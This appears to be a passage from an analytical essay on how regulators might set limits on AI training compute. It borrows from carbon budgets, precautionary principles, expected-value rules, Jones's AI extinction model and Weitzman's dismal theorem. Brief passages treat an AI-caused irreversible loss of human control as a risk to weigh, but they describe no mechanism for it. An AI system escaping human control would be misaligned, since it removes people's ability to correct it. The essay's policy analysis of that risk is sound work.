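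According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), an official environmental advisory council calculated that Germany could emit 6.7 gigatonnes of CO2 from 2020 onwards. The council started from the IPCC's global budgets, chose a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.75 °C, and gave Germany a share equal to its 1.1% of the world's population. The law allowed slightly more than 6 gigatonnes by 2030. That would leave less than one gigatonne for all later emissions, although the country would still be far from climate neutrality in 2030.

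For the global budget, the IPCC had given possible errors of 400 gigatonnes in either direction for the climate's response, 250 for past warming and 250 for future emissions of other gases. Its budget for a 67% chance of staying below 1.5 °C was only 420 gigatonnes. The German government thought uncertainties this large ruled out any conclusion from the estimates. The court disagreed, and pointed out that the true budget could just as well be smaller than the council's figure. It held that the constitution gives lawmakers a special duty of care where damage may be serious or irreversible, and that they must take even mere indications of such damage into account if these are reliable enough.

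Yet the court found no breach of the budget. It held that the figure of 6.7 gigatonnes was too uncertain to serve as an exact legal benchmark, and that the permitted emissions would in any case nearly exhaust the budget without exceeding it. But it ruled that the lack of adequate rules for the years after 2030 was unconstitutional. By allowing most of the budget to be used early, the law risked drastic restrictions on people's freedom later. The legislature had until the end of 2022 to set out how emissions would be reduced after 2030.

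Buser (2022), in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, criticises this treatment of uncertainty. The court let uncertainty widen the legislature's discretion, but he thinks the extreme dangers were a reason for stricter review. The court had itself discussed a safety margin, under which lawmakers would aim for a target some distance from possible tipping points. Buser also suggests that the court could have reduced the uncertainty by adjusting the burden of proof and requiring at least a per-capita calculation of Germany's share.

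His criticism seems right for the uncertainty about the climate's response. The council had already allowed for that uncertainty when it chose a 67% chance of success, so using it again as a reason not to enforce the budget partly defeats the purpose of choosing a probability. The criticism is less convincing for Germany's share of the world total. The budget could be divided in other ways, the constitution doesn't prescribe one, and a probability distribution can't settle which is fair.

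### The precautionary principle

The court was applying a version of the *precautionary principle*, the idea that people should act against a serious threat before they are certain it is real. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under that principle, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage.

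Precautionary principles were partly a response to experience. Regulators had often disregarded possible harms because nobody had proved a causal link, as with asbestos and lung disease, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. By the time scientists established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

The Rio wording removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't specify how much a regulator should do. A group of scientists, lawyers, officials and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 wrote a stronger version. Under it, people should take precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. For AI, that might mean a developer has to show that a large training run is safe before starting it. Neither version contains a number,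 and a precautionary budget is one way to supply one.

The most cautious way to set the accepted chance of overshoot is to plan for the worst case. Under the *maximin* rule, people choose the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. In the running example, any limit above 10^24 might lead to the loss D, so they would choose 10^24, just as they would with a tolerance of zero. Applying this rule everywhere would be absurd, because almost anything worth doing could conceivably end in disaster.

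The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore argued in 2006 that worst-case reasoning is sensible only under certain conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, they are:

- people can't know the probabilities of the outcomes, or know them only very insecurely;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
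- the options they would reject could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Gardiner thinks the conditions fit some central cases of precaution, such as buying insurance. He sees the argument over climate policy as a dispute about whether the conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable, and he thinks people who disagree about that can still accept the principle.

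For training compute, the condition about probabilities is easy to meet. Much of the disagreement is about whether the feared outcomes are realistic. The philosopher Hopster observes that scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that a threat has to be a realistic possibility, but that leaves open what counts as realistic for a machine nobody has built. The condition about gains may be the hardest to satisfy, because someone who expects larger models to cure diseases cares a great deal about gains above the guaranteed minimum.

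*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's claim to have captured the central cases. It points instead to a variety of precautionary practices in navigation, which do not form a single scale from weak to strong. Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When they are met, several rules that usually conflict would all recommend precaution, so such a case gives little guidance when the conditions hold only in part, as they do in most decisions about limits.

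*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for giving extra weight to bad outcomes. One is aversion to ambiguity, where people can't assign sharp probabilities and so decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is aversion to risk, which leads people to pay more attention to the worse outcomes. A low tolerance for overshoot in a carbon budget mostly reflects risk aversion, since the probabilities are fairly well founded. With compute, ambiguity aversion is probably the larger reason. A regulator who accepts only a 1% chance of overshoot may do so because she doesn't trust the distribution, in which case her reasons don't justify a figure as precise as 1%.

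### Precaution has risks of its own

The best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that it forbids everything, including precaution. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that in the cases that matter, every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. Strict approval rules for new medicines, for instance, protect patients from side effects but make other patients wait for treatment. A strong principle that forbids any step with a risk of serious harm would therefore forbid both regulating and not regulating, and Sunstein calls it "literally paralyzing".

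He does not deny that a small chance of disaster can justify spending a lot to prevent it. But he argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people miss some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice what a new technology might destroy and overlook what it might provide. They give more attention to dangers that come easily to mind than to equally large ones that don't. They also neglect the wider effects of regulation, and many assume that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human intervention.

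Gardiner's conditions offer one way to avoid this contradiction. They restrict worst-case reasoning to choices where the cautious option guarantees an acceptable outcome and the alternatives don't. If a ban could lead to disaster, it offers no such guarantee, so the principle doesn't apply. But Steel thinks this restriction exposes Gardiner to the opposite objection, that the principle is trivial. Critics agree that people should prevent a catastrophe when they can do so for certain while giving up almost nothing, but they say real decisions are rarely like that.

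Steel also rejects some other replies. One is to count only threats that meet a minimum standard of evidence, but the contradiction returns whenever the harms of the precaution meet it too. Another is to consider only the danger that is salient in the context. A surgeon who gives antibiotics before an operation would then be taking a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria would not count. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and serious harm in this way.

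His own answer relies on *proportionality*, which means that a precaution should match how plausible and how severe the threat is. He splits this into two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

One version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity if there is some scientific evidence that it will cause an irreversible catastrophe. If such evidence existed for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the principle would support a limit, provided there was no similar evidence that the limit would cause an irreversible catastrophe. A limit that only slowed economic growth would meet this condition. But if there were equally good evidence that only a larger model could prevent a devastating pandemic, the principle would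 also count against the limit and so couldn't justify it.

This answers the charge of paralysis, because people can use the principle to choose between options as long as the dangers differ in kind or in how well the evidence supports them. They can still dispute which harms count as catastrophic. If medicines arrive later, some people die who would have lived. That is irreversible for them, and a critic could call it a catastrophe too if the numbers were large enough. The choice then depends largely on how people describe the harm.

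A precautionary budget never forbids every option, because each accepted chance of overshoot yields exactly one limit. It avoids this problem by considering only the risk of overshoot and ignoring any harm the limit itself may do, which is close to the narrow view that Sunstein criticises.

### What the rule leaves out

In the running example, a regulator who accepts a 10% chance of overshoot sets the limit at 10^24.6, whatever the values of v (the benefit of each factor of ten) and D (the further loss from overshoot). At that limit, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.6v and a 10% chance of losing D, so her average result is 0.54v − 0.1D.

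If D equals v, this comes to 0.44v. A tolerance of 50% would give her 1.5v − 0.5D, or v, more than twice as much. But if D is 100v, a tolerance of 10% gives an average of about −9.5v, and even a tolerance of 1% gives −0.9v. She would do better to keep the limit at 10^24, even though she would gain nothing. So a 10% tolerance is much too strict when the loss is small and much too lax when it is large.

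The rule also treats all overshoots alike, whatever their size. For carbon, this matters little at low tolerances. If the world emitted all of van der Ploeg's 994 gigatonnes and R turned out to be at its 99th percentile, his equation gives warming of about 2.2 °C. That counts as a failure, but the world would not be very different from one at 2 °C. Nobody can say the same about a training run ten times above the safe total, because nobody knows how the harm grows with the excess.

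Van der Ploeg uses an economic model to find the best policy when benefits and losses count and there is no temperature limit. Under that policy, the world burns 2,328 gigatonnes, more than twice the 994 that his precautionary budget allows, and warming peaks at 2.6 °C. His explanation is that standard estimates of climate damage are too low because they omit the risk of tipping points. He would have to multiply the damage estimate by 2.8 for the model's best policy to stay within 994 gigatonnes. Someone who trusted the original estimate could as easily conclude that the budget is too strict, and the rule provides no way to tell which of them is right.

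Fitzpatrick and Kelley estimate a 5% welfare loss from probabilistic temperature targets, partly because such targets are inflexible and make policy respond too strongly to passing changes in the weather. Van der Ploeg replies that this loss may be acceptable if a clear target gets governments to act. He also sees an advantage in governments being able to agree on a safe carbon budget without first agreeing on how much weight to give the welfare of future generations, which economists have debated for decades.

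That is an advantage in a negotiation, although governments still face the question when they choose the temperature and the tolerance. Van der Ploeg uses a tolerance of 10% in his main calculations instead of the IPCC's one third, and says that even 10% may be too high because the damage beyond 2 °C could be so large. It is sensible to let the size of the loss influence the tolerance, but the rule gives no way to work out whether a larger loss calls for 5% or 0.1%.

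## Expected-value limits: weighing benefit against loss

Under an expected-value rule, the size of the loss relative to the benefits determines the chance of overshoot a regulator accepts, so she doesn't have to choose a risk tolerance in advance.

### The average safe total is the wrong limit

It is easy to average the wrong thing. Someone who has a probability distribution for the safe total may calculate its mean and set the limit there, since the mean looks like the best single guess. In the running example, the mean of S is

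(10^30 − 10^24) / ln(10^6) ≈ 7.2 × 10^28 FLOP

This is 4.86 orders of magnitude above the bottom of the range, so a limit at that level has an 81% chance (4.86/6) of being too high.

The mean is so high because the largest values dominate it. A safe total of 10^30 adds a million times as much to the average as one of 10^24. If the regulator averaged the orders of magnitude instead, she would get 10^27, which is 72 times lower and has a 50% chance of overshoot. The "expected safe total" therefore depends on the scale she uses, and neither average accounts for the consequences of setting the wrong limit.

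An expected-value rule averages the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the loss D is 3v, or three times the benefit of a tenfold increase in the limit. A limit at the mean has a 19% chance of bringing 4.86v and an 81% chance of losing 3v, for an average of about −1.5v. A limit of 10^24, which is worth zero, would be better. Even if overshoot only wiped out the benefits, a limit at the mean would average 0.92v, compared with 1.5v for a limit of 10^27.

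The same mistake does less harm with carbon, where the range is narrow. Van der Ploeg's carbon budget assuming the mean climate response had about a 45% chance of overshoot.

### Comparing one more step with everything at stake

For a limit that allows x factors of ten above 10^24, the average result is

(1 − x/6) × vx − (x/6) × D

The best limit x is the point where raising it another step stops being worthwhile. Raising the limit slightly makes a difference only if the safe total, S, is above the current limit, because otherwise overshoot happens anyway. The *hazard* is the chance that the next step crosses S, given that no earlier step has. In the running example, S is then equally likely to lie anywhere in the 6 − x factors of ten above the limit, so the hazard is 1/(6 − x) per factor of ten.

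If the step does cross the threshold, society suffers the loss D and also forfeits the benefits vx that it would otherwise have kept. The regulator should therefore raise the limit until the benefit of the next step equals the hazard times everything she would then lose:

v = (vx + D) / (6 − x)

Solving for x gives x = 3 − D/2v, so the limit is

L = 10^(27 − D/2v)

With D at 3v, the limit is 10^25.5. Raising it by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 26%, would add a benefit of 0.1v. The chance of crossing the threshold would be 0.1/4.5, or 2.2%, and the amount at stake would be 1.5v + 3v = 4.5v, so the expected loss would also be 0.1v. A further step is worth taking only below 10^25.5, because above it the expected loss exceeds the benefit.

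The limits for other losses are as follows:

| Further loss D | Limit in FLOP | Chance of overshoot | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 50% | 1.5v |
| v | 10^26.5 | 42% | 1.04v |
| 3v | 10^25.5 | 25% | 0.38v |
| 4.8v | 10^24.6 | 10% | 0.06v |
| 6v or more | 10^24 | 0% | 0 |

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the loss that a given risk tolerance implies. A regulator who accepts a 10% chance of overshoot is acting as if the loss were 4.8v, and one who accepts 1% is acting as if it were about 5.9v. Someone who struggles to defend a risk tolerance can at least ask whether the implied loss is believable.

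Once the loss equals the benefit of the whole range, 6v, the rule permits nothing above 10^24, because the log-uniform distribution puts a hazard of one in six per factor of ten even at the bottom of the range. If the probability density instead rises steadily from zero at 10^24 to a peak at 10^27, then falls back to zero at 10^30, the first steps are nearly safe. A loss of 6v then gives a limit of about 10^25.2, with a 7.5% chance of overshoot. The limit keeps falling as the loss grows but never reaches 10^24. For large losses, the limit depends heavily on the shape of the lower tail, where there is the least evidence.

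### Less certainty can mean a higher limit

Suppose the regulator becomes less certain and widens the range to between 10^23 and 10^31, still log-uniform. Benefits still count only from 10^24, and D is still 3v. Her expected-value limit rises from 10^25.5 to 10^26, while a precautionary budget with a 10% tolerance falls from 10^24.6 to 10^23.8.

The two limits move apart because they depend on different ends of the range. The precautionary budget lies close to the bottom, so it falls when the bottom falls. The marginal condition depends only on the part of the range above the present limit. With the limit at 10^25.5, the range now extends 5.5 factors of ten above it instead of 4.5, which lowers the hazard from 22% to 18% per factor of ten. The amount at stake is still 4.5v, so raising the limit further is still worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile at 10^26, where the hazard is 20%, the stake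 has grown to 5v and the chance of overshoot is 37.5%.

In this example, a regulator who knows less should accept a larger risk because her wider range adds higher possible safe totals, while the lower ones it adds can't make overshoot any worse than −D.

The higher limit is also only slightly better than a limit of 10^23. Its average result is 0.125v, whereas 10^23 would bring zero for certain. If D were 3.5v instead of 3v, the marginal condition would give 10^25.75, but the average there would be slightly negative, and the regulator should choose 10^23. This modest change in the estimated loss would cut the limit by a factor of 1,000. The marginal condition finds only the best of the nearby limits, so she has to check separately whether permitting nothing would be better.

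Greater uncertainty doesn't always raise the limit. The following ranges all have the same midpoint, 10^27, with D at 3v:

| Range for the safe total | Expected-value limit | Chance of overshoot | Budget at 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10^27 | 10^27 | 0% | 10^27 |
| 10^26 to 10^28 | 10^26 | 0% | 10^26.2 |
| 10^25 to 10^29 | 10^25 | 0% | 10^25.4 |
| 10^24 to 10^30 | 10^25.5 | 25% | 10^24.6 |
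| 10^23 to 10^31 | 10^26 | 37.5% | 10^23.8 |

The expected-value limit first falls and then rises as the range of possible safe totals widens. When the range is narrow, the regulator can avoid all risk by giving up one or two factors of ten of compute, and she does so because the potential loss is so large. When the range is wide, avoiding all risk would require giving up most of the benefits, and each factor of ten she gives up removes less of the risk. When the range spans two or four factors of ten, the expected-value rule is stricter than a 10% precautionary budget.

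Brozović and Schlenker (2011), in *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold*, found the same pattern in a more realistic setting. The 2007 working version, *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, describes a system such as a lake that receives phosphorus from farms. Above some pollution level, the lake switches to a worse state in which it recycles extra phosphorus every year. The manager weighs the benefits of allowing pollution against the damage it does, and can reverse the switch.

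A manager who is certain that the lake will stay just below the threshold gains nothing by cutting pollution further. With some uncertainty, a cut becomes worthwhile because it lowers the chance of crossing the threshold. With a great deal of uncertainty, the threshold could be almost anywhere, so the same cut costs as much but hardly lowers that chance. Precaution therefore rises and then falls as uncertainty grows.

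Brozović and Schlenker use this to explain a familiar dispute, in which one side wants less pollution until the uncertainty shrinks and the other wants no costly cuts until then. Both positions can be consistent even if the two sides share the same goals and agree about how the lake works, because they may start with different beliefs about the threshold. Disagreements about compute limits could have the same cause. Someone who widens her range for the safe total from two factors of ten to four should want a lower limit, while someone who widens it from six to eight should want a higher one.

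*Optimal management with potential regime shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2011) shows that a possible threshold should make a manager more careful if her actions affect the chance of a shift and the shift changes how the system behaves. If the shift destroys the resource altogether, earlier research gives no clear answer. These findings are compatible with the lake model, where a possible threshold is a reason for some precaution but the best amount of precaution can fall as uncertainty grows.

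### Planning for uncertainty in climate policy

For carbon, allowing for uncertainty makes the expected-value limit stricter. Gasser, Rezai and colleagues (2026), in *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks*, combined DICE, an economic model that weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, with a simplified climate model. They used observations and more detailed models to draw 600 equally likely versions of the climate, then looked for the best policy in two ways.

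In the *ex-post* approach, which most studies use, they found the best policy for each of the 600 versions separately, as if governments knew which one was true. In the *ex-ante* approach, they looked for one policy with the best average result over all 600. Real governments need a policy of the ex-ante kind, since they have to act before they know. The results were:

| | Separate policies (median) | One policy for all versions |
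|---|---|---|
| CO2 emitted from 2015 until net zero | 740 gigatonnes | 360 gigatonnes |
| Year of net-zero CO2 emissions | 2064 | 2041 |
| Carbon price in 2030, per tonne | $250 | $425 |
| Median peak warming | 1.6 °C | 1.5 °C |

Planning for the uncertainty in advance cut the budget by about half and brought net zero forward by 23 years. The carbon price of $425 (in 2015 dollars) was above the 99th percentile of the prices that were best for a single known climate.

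Taking the median of 600 separately chosen budgets is close to the mistake of using the average safe total. Governments need the budget that does best under uncertainty, but the median shows what the best budget would typically be if there were none. The two budgets differ because damage grows faster than warming. If damage rose with the square of warming, for example, an even chance of 1 °C or 3 °C would do an average of 5 units of damage, whereas a certain 2 °C would do 4. A loss also hurts people more when they are already poor, which gives the worst cases more weight.

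This also explains why uncertainty can push the limit in opposite directions for carbon and for the running example. In the climate model, a more sensitive climate means greater damage, so a wide range includes some very bad outcomes. In the running example, the loss is D however large the overshoot. If a training run far above the safe total did much more harm than one just above it, a wider range would be a stronger reason for a low limit.

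When the aim was to stay below a fixed temperature at the lowest cost, the effect on the budget was smaller, at least for 2 °C. For an even chance of staying below 2 °C, the ex-ante budget was 1,670 gigatonnes from 2015, compared with a median of 1,870 for the separate policies, and the 2030 carbon price was only 8% higher. For 1.5 °C, the ex-ante budget was 470 gigatonnes, compared with 930 for the separate policies, and the price was 64% higher.

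Gasser and colleagues also tried other targets, and concluded that the additional effort depends on how strict the target is, how irreversible the harm is and how poorly scientists understand it. Keeping the thaw of permafrost carbon below 30% with 66% probability raised the 2030 carbon price by 138%. Limiting how fast the sea rises had only a small effect on the price, even though the physics is very uncertain, because the rise can slow again later.

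The world, emitting roughly 40 gigatonnes a year, had used up the 360-gigatonne budget by about 2024. The calculation assumes that scientists learn nothing more about the climate, while the separate policies assume that governments know everything at once. A plan that allowed for gradual learning would therefore fall somewhere between the two.

The estimate of damage may matter even more than the treatment of uncertainty. Van der Ploeg's economic model allowed a budget of 2,328 gigatonnes from 2015, about three times the median of 740 that Gasser and colleagues get from the same kind of rule before they plan for uncertainty. Gasser and colleagues use a newer estimate of economic damage and newer assumptions about how much weight to give the future, which probably account for most of the gap.

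### Jones on economic growth and the risk of extinction

To apply the rule to the worst outcomes people fear from AI, a regulator has to weigh higher incomes against the possible death of everyone. The economist Charles Jones offers a way to do this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version *The AI Dilemma*, 2024).

In his simplest model, society decides how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a probability δ of human extinction. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT) and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

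δ × v(c) < g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption (it has nothing to do with v in the running example). In the United States, a typical estimate of the value of a year of life is $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is about 6.

This is the same marginal condition as before, with extra growth on one side and the hazard times everything at stake on the other. Jones's model has no hidden threshold, so the hazard is the same every year. Society eventually stops because the stake grows. As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and another year of life is worth more dollars.

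The parameter γ measures how fast the value of extra consumption declines as people get richer. When γ is 1 (*log utility*), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being cannot rise above a fixed ceiling.

With growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should run the AI until v(c) reaches 10. Jones gets these results:

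| γ | Years of running the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With log utility, the best choice in the model is to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice for all three values of γ is not to run the AI at all, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%. The best choice changes from running the AI to not running it at an annual risk of about 1.7%. Jones says the risk figures are completely made up, and nobody can currently estimate such a risk precisely enough to know whether it is above or below 1.7%.

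With log utility, we can apply his valuation to the running example. Suppose overshoot means extinction and each factor of ten in the compute limit permanently multiplies everyone's consumption by the same amount. The loss D is then 6, and the benefit v is the natural logarithm of that multiple. The expected-value limit is above 10^24 only if D is less than 6v, so v must be greater than 1, which means each tenfold increase in compute must multiply consumption by more than 2.7. A limit of 10^25.5 would require a multiple of 7.4. These figures depend on the invented range for S, but they show roughly how large the benefits must be to outweigh a one-in-six chance of extinction for each factor of ten.

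In another version, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts the AI, and Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The largest acceptable risks are:

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
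| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If well-being has a low enough ceiling, even infinite consumption is worth only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction are the same kind of benefit and don't lose value as people get richer. A regulator who accepts this would have to consider what larger training runs are likely to do for medicine before setting a compute limit.

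Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If γ is 2 and AI makes consumption infinite without changing mortality, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If the AI also halves mortality, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. In Jones's simplified example, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, so someone who counts total well-being would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. Many people would take this as an argument against simply adding up well-being.

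Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths it involves should accept less risk than his tables suggest. He also leaves out spending on safety and the option to delay until the AI is less dangerous. His slides for a 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, list a follow-up paper on how much to spend to reduce the risk. An online post, *'The AI Dilemma'*, summarised Jones's paper and added pauses to the model, but its code at first found only the best of the nearby options, which was not always the best overall. A correction in August 2025 showed that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

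Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes two kinds of danger. *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a more capable model, and *state hazard* builds up each month that a model of a given ability is in use. The running example has only step hazard, because S depends on the size of the run. If state hazard is large, slowing development can increase the total danger, because the world spends more months at each level of ability.

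Gan measures catastrophe and benefits in different units. In a scenario that uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the developer first puts all its compute into safety research and then follows its original path with a delay, the chance falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan doesn't calculate a break-even point, but dividing 13 by the 67 percentage points of avoided risk gives about 0.2. Under an expected-value rule, the slower path is therefore better if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds a fifth of the value of five years of AI services. The catastrophe in this scenario, an irreversible loss of human control, would surely be a greater loss than that. When the difference in risk is this large, the regulator doesn't need a precise figure for D, although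 the 75% is a guess.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

All these calculations assume that the expected loss is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that for some catastrophes it may not be. Economists call this result the *dismal theorem*.

The expected loss is the sum of the losses from all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the harm to well-being is proportional to 1/c, where c is remaining consumption, so that every tenfold drop in consumption does ten times as much harm. If each further tenfold drop is a hundred times less likely than the one before, it adds a tenth as much to the expected loss, and the total stays finite. If each is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit.

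A distribution has a *fat tail* when probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Under a bell curve, a value ten standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about 1 in 10^23, assuming the standard deviation is known. If people have to estimate it from limited data, the true spread might be larger than their estimate, so they should use the t-distribution, which has fatter tails. With about half a dozen observations, a value that looks equally extreme then has a probability of roughly 1 in 12,000.

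Weitzman argues that people are always in this position with unprecedented catastrophes. Past experience contains few or no extreme events, so it can't show how quickly their probability falls as they become more severe. He proves that, under a wide class of assumptions about well-being, the expected value of one more unit of future consumption becomes infinite. Taken literally, this result means that society should give up almost anything today to guarantee slightly more consumption in the future, and comparing costs with benefits no longer gives a usable answer.

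His illustration was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. From 22 published studies, he judged that it had a 5% chance of exceeding 7 °C and a 1% chance of exceeding 10 °C. After allowing for feedbacks such as methane from thawing soils, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10 °C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C. He described these as extremely crude estimates and said the argument didn't depend on the exact numbers.

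To get a finite answer, Weitzman caps how much society would pay to avoid the end of civilisation, much as governments use a *value of a statistical life* when deciding how much to spend on preventing one death. The resulting policy depends heavily on this cap, which he expects to be very large. Jones's model similarly keeps the loss from extinction large but finite by giving extinction a well-being of zero.

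In the running example, D plays this role. Any D above 6v, finite or infinite, would put the limit at 10^24, where the maximin rule also puts it. Under the log-uniform distribution, a regulator can therefore reach the most cautious conclusion without believing that any loss is infinite. She only needs to believe that the loss from overshoot would exceed the benefit of the whole range of compute.

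### Replies to Weitzman

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus accepts that rare extremes can matter a great deal but argues that an infinite loss requires very special assumptions. The final version of his reply is *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011).

One of these assumptions is that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus asks what society should pay to deflect an asteroid that might wipe out all consumption. If the harm were infinite, society should spend $10 trillion even if the probability were 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like this, and doing so would be hard to defend. Formulas for well-being that work at ordinary incomes can give odd results at much lower ones. When γ is 2, Jones's formula implies that life on less than a seventh of average American consumption is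 worse than death, and many people who live on less than that would disagree.

A fat tail is also not enough by itself. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to c^k, so a small k means a fat tail, and α measures aversion to risk, as γ does in Jones's model. The expected loss is finite as long as

k + 2 − α > 0

It is finite when k is 1.5 and α is 2.5, but not when k is 1 and α is 3.5. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on two numbers that nobody knows precisely, one of which describes people's preferences.

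Nordhaus adds that the theorem contains no policies. If no one could deflect the largest asteroids, their probability would not affect how much to spend on deflecting smaller ones, even if the expected loss from all asteroids were infinite. A regulator should compare what happens with and without a given limit, and any danger that is the same in both cases cancels out. This is probably his most useful objection for setting limits, and it fits the marginal condition, under which only the harm that the next step might cause counts against taking that step.

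Nordhaus also disputes the climate figures. Weitzman averaged the 95th percentiles of separate studies, which overstates the uncertainty if the studies are even partly independent. In Nordhaus's example, one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000. Their 95th percentiles for the same quantity are 0.70 and 0.02, which average 0.36. Pooling the data gives 0.02, because the small study adds almost nothing.

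Nordhaus derives an upper bound on the climate's sensitivity from an Antarctic ice core covering 400,000 years. Carbon dioxide and temperature rose and fell together, partly because warming releases carbon dioxide, so the simple relationship between them exaggerates the effect of the gas. From this he derives a ceiling of about 12 °C. He cites a proof by Costello and colleagues that such a ceiling removes the infinite loss. But the ceiling makes the loss finite only if some consumption would survive at 12 °C, and even then the loss could be enormous. Nordhaus calls this case *weak tail dominance*, where rare extremes strongly affect the best policy, but that policy stabilizes as analysts include ever rarer ones.

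Finally, he looked at how often economies collapsed in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in about 1% of the ten-year periods, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. The frequency of declines fell quickly enough with their size that the theorem would apply only if people were more averse to risk than economists normally find. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a country in crisis can trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, but no one could help if the whole world collapsed. Weitzman's point was also that we can't learn the odds of something unprecedented from past data.

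Nordhaus includes "robotic enslavement" among the other tail events that deserve attention. For AI, a regulator has no evidence like the ice core that could set an upper bound on the danger, so an expected-value limit on compute depends on the value of D she is willing to defend.

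## Rules for when the probabilities are in dispute

An expected-value rule needs one probability distribution for the safe total, but experts may give a regulator different ones. Suppose she consults two experts about the running example. The cautious expert gives the same log-uniform range as before, from 10^24 to 10^30 FLOP, and the optimistic expert gives a log-uniform range from 10^26 to 10^32. The further loss from overshoot, D, is 3v, and benefits count from 10^24 in both cases. By the marginal condition, the best limit is 10^25.5 FLOP if the cautious expert is right and 10^26.5 if the optimistic one is.

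### Why a single distribution may be unjustified

Heal and Millner (2014), in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, explain why statisticians can't settle such a disagreement in the usual way, by pooling the data, even for climate sensitivity, one of the most studied numbers in climate science. They compare about twenty published distributions. Nearly all give a sensitivity below 1 °C a very low probability, but they differ widely about the high values, which matter most to a cautious decision-maker. The climate models behind them aren't independent, because they share many features and their builders calibrate them on related data. Nobody can measure how much the models overlap. Scientists also can't find out which model is best, because they have only one Earth to test them on.

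All the models could also omit the same risk. As Heal and Millner point out, scientists didn't recognise until the 1990s that warming might disrupt the circulation of the Atlantic Ocean.

When experts disagree about the probabilities, economists call the situation *ambiguity* or *deep uncertainty*. The problem is probably worse for compute than in some other fields, because the experts have no shared physical theory to calibrate. One expert might start from the trend in test scores and another from the absence of serious harm so far, and there is no agreed way to combine the two kinds of evidence.

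### Deciding without probabilities

The maximin rule, under which the regulator picks the limit with the least bad worst outcome, needs only a ranking of the possible outcomes. As before, it gives 10^24, the highest limit that rules out a loss. Both experts would object, because neither expects any gain at 10^24, while at 10^26 the cautious expert expects an average gain of 0.33v and the optimistic expert 2v.

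Heal and Millner describe a softer version, in which the decision-maker also gives some weight to the best outcome. This works badly here because no weight leads to a limit between 10^24 and 10^32. The best outcome under a limit of 10^32 is 8v, and the worst is −3v, the same as under every other limit above 10^24. The rule therefore gives a limit of 10^32, the highest safe total that anyone considers possible, if the worst outcome gets less than 73% of the weight, and 10^24 if it gets more.

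Under the *minimax regret* rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, the regulator considers how much better she could have done. Her regret is the best result she could have had, given the true safe total, minus the result she gets. She chooses the limit whose largest possible regret is smallest. For a limit x factors of ten above 10^24, there are two cases to check:

- If the safe total is 10^32, she could have had 8v but gets only vx, so her regret is (8 − x)v.
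- If the safe total is just below her limit, she could have had almost vx but loses 3v, so her regret is almost (x + 3)v.

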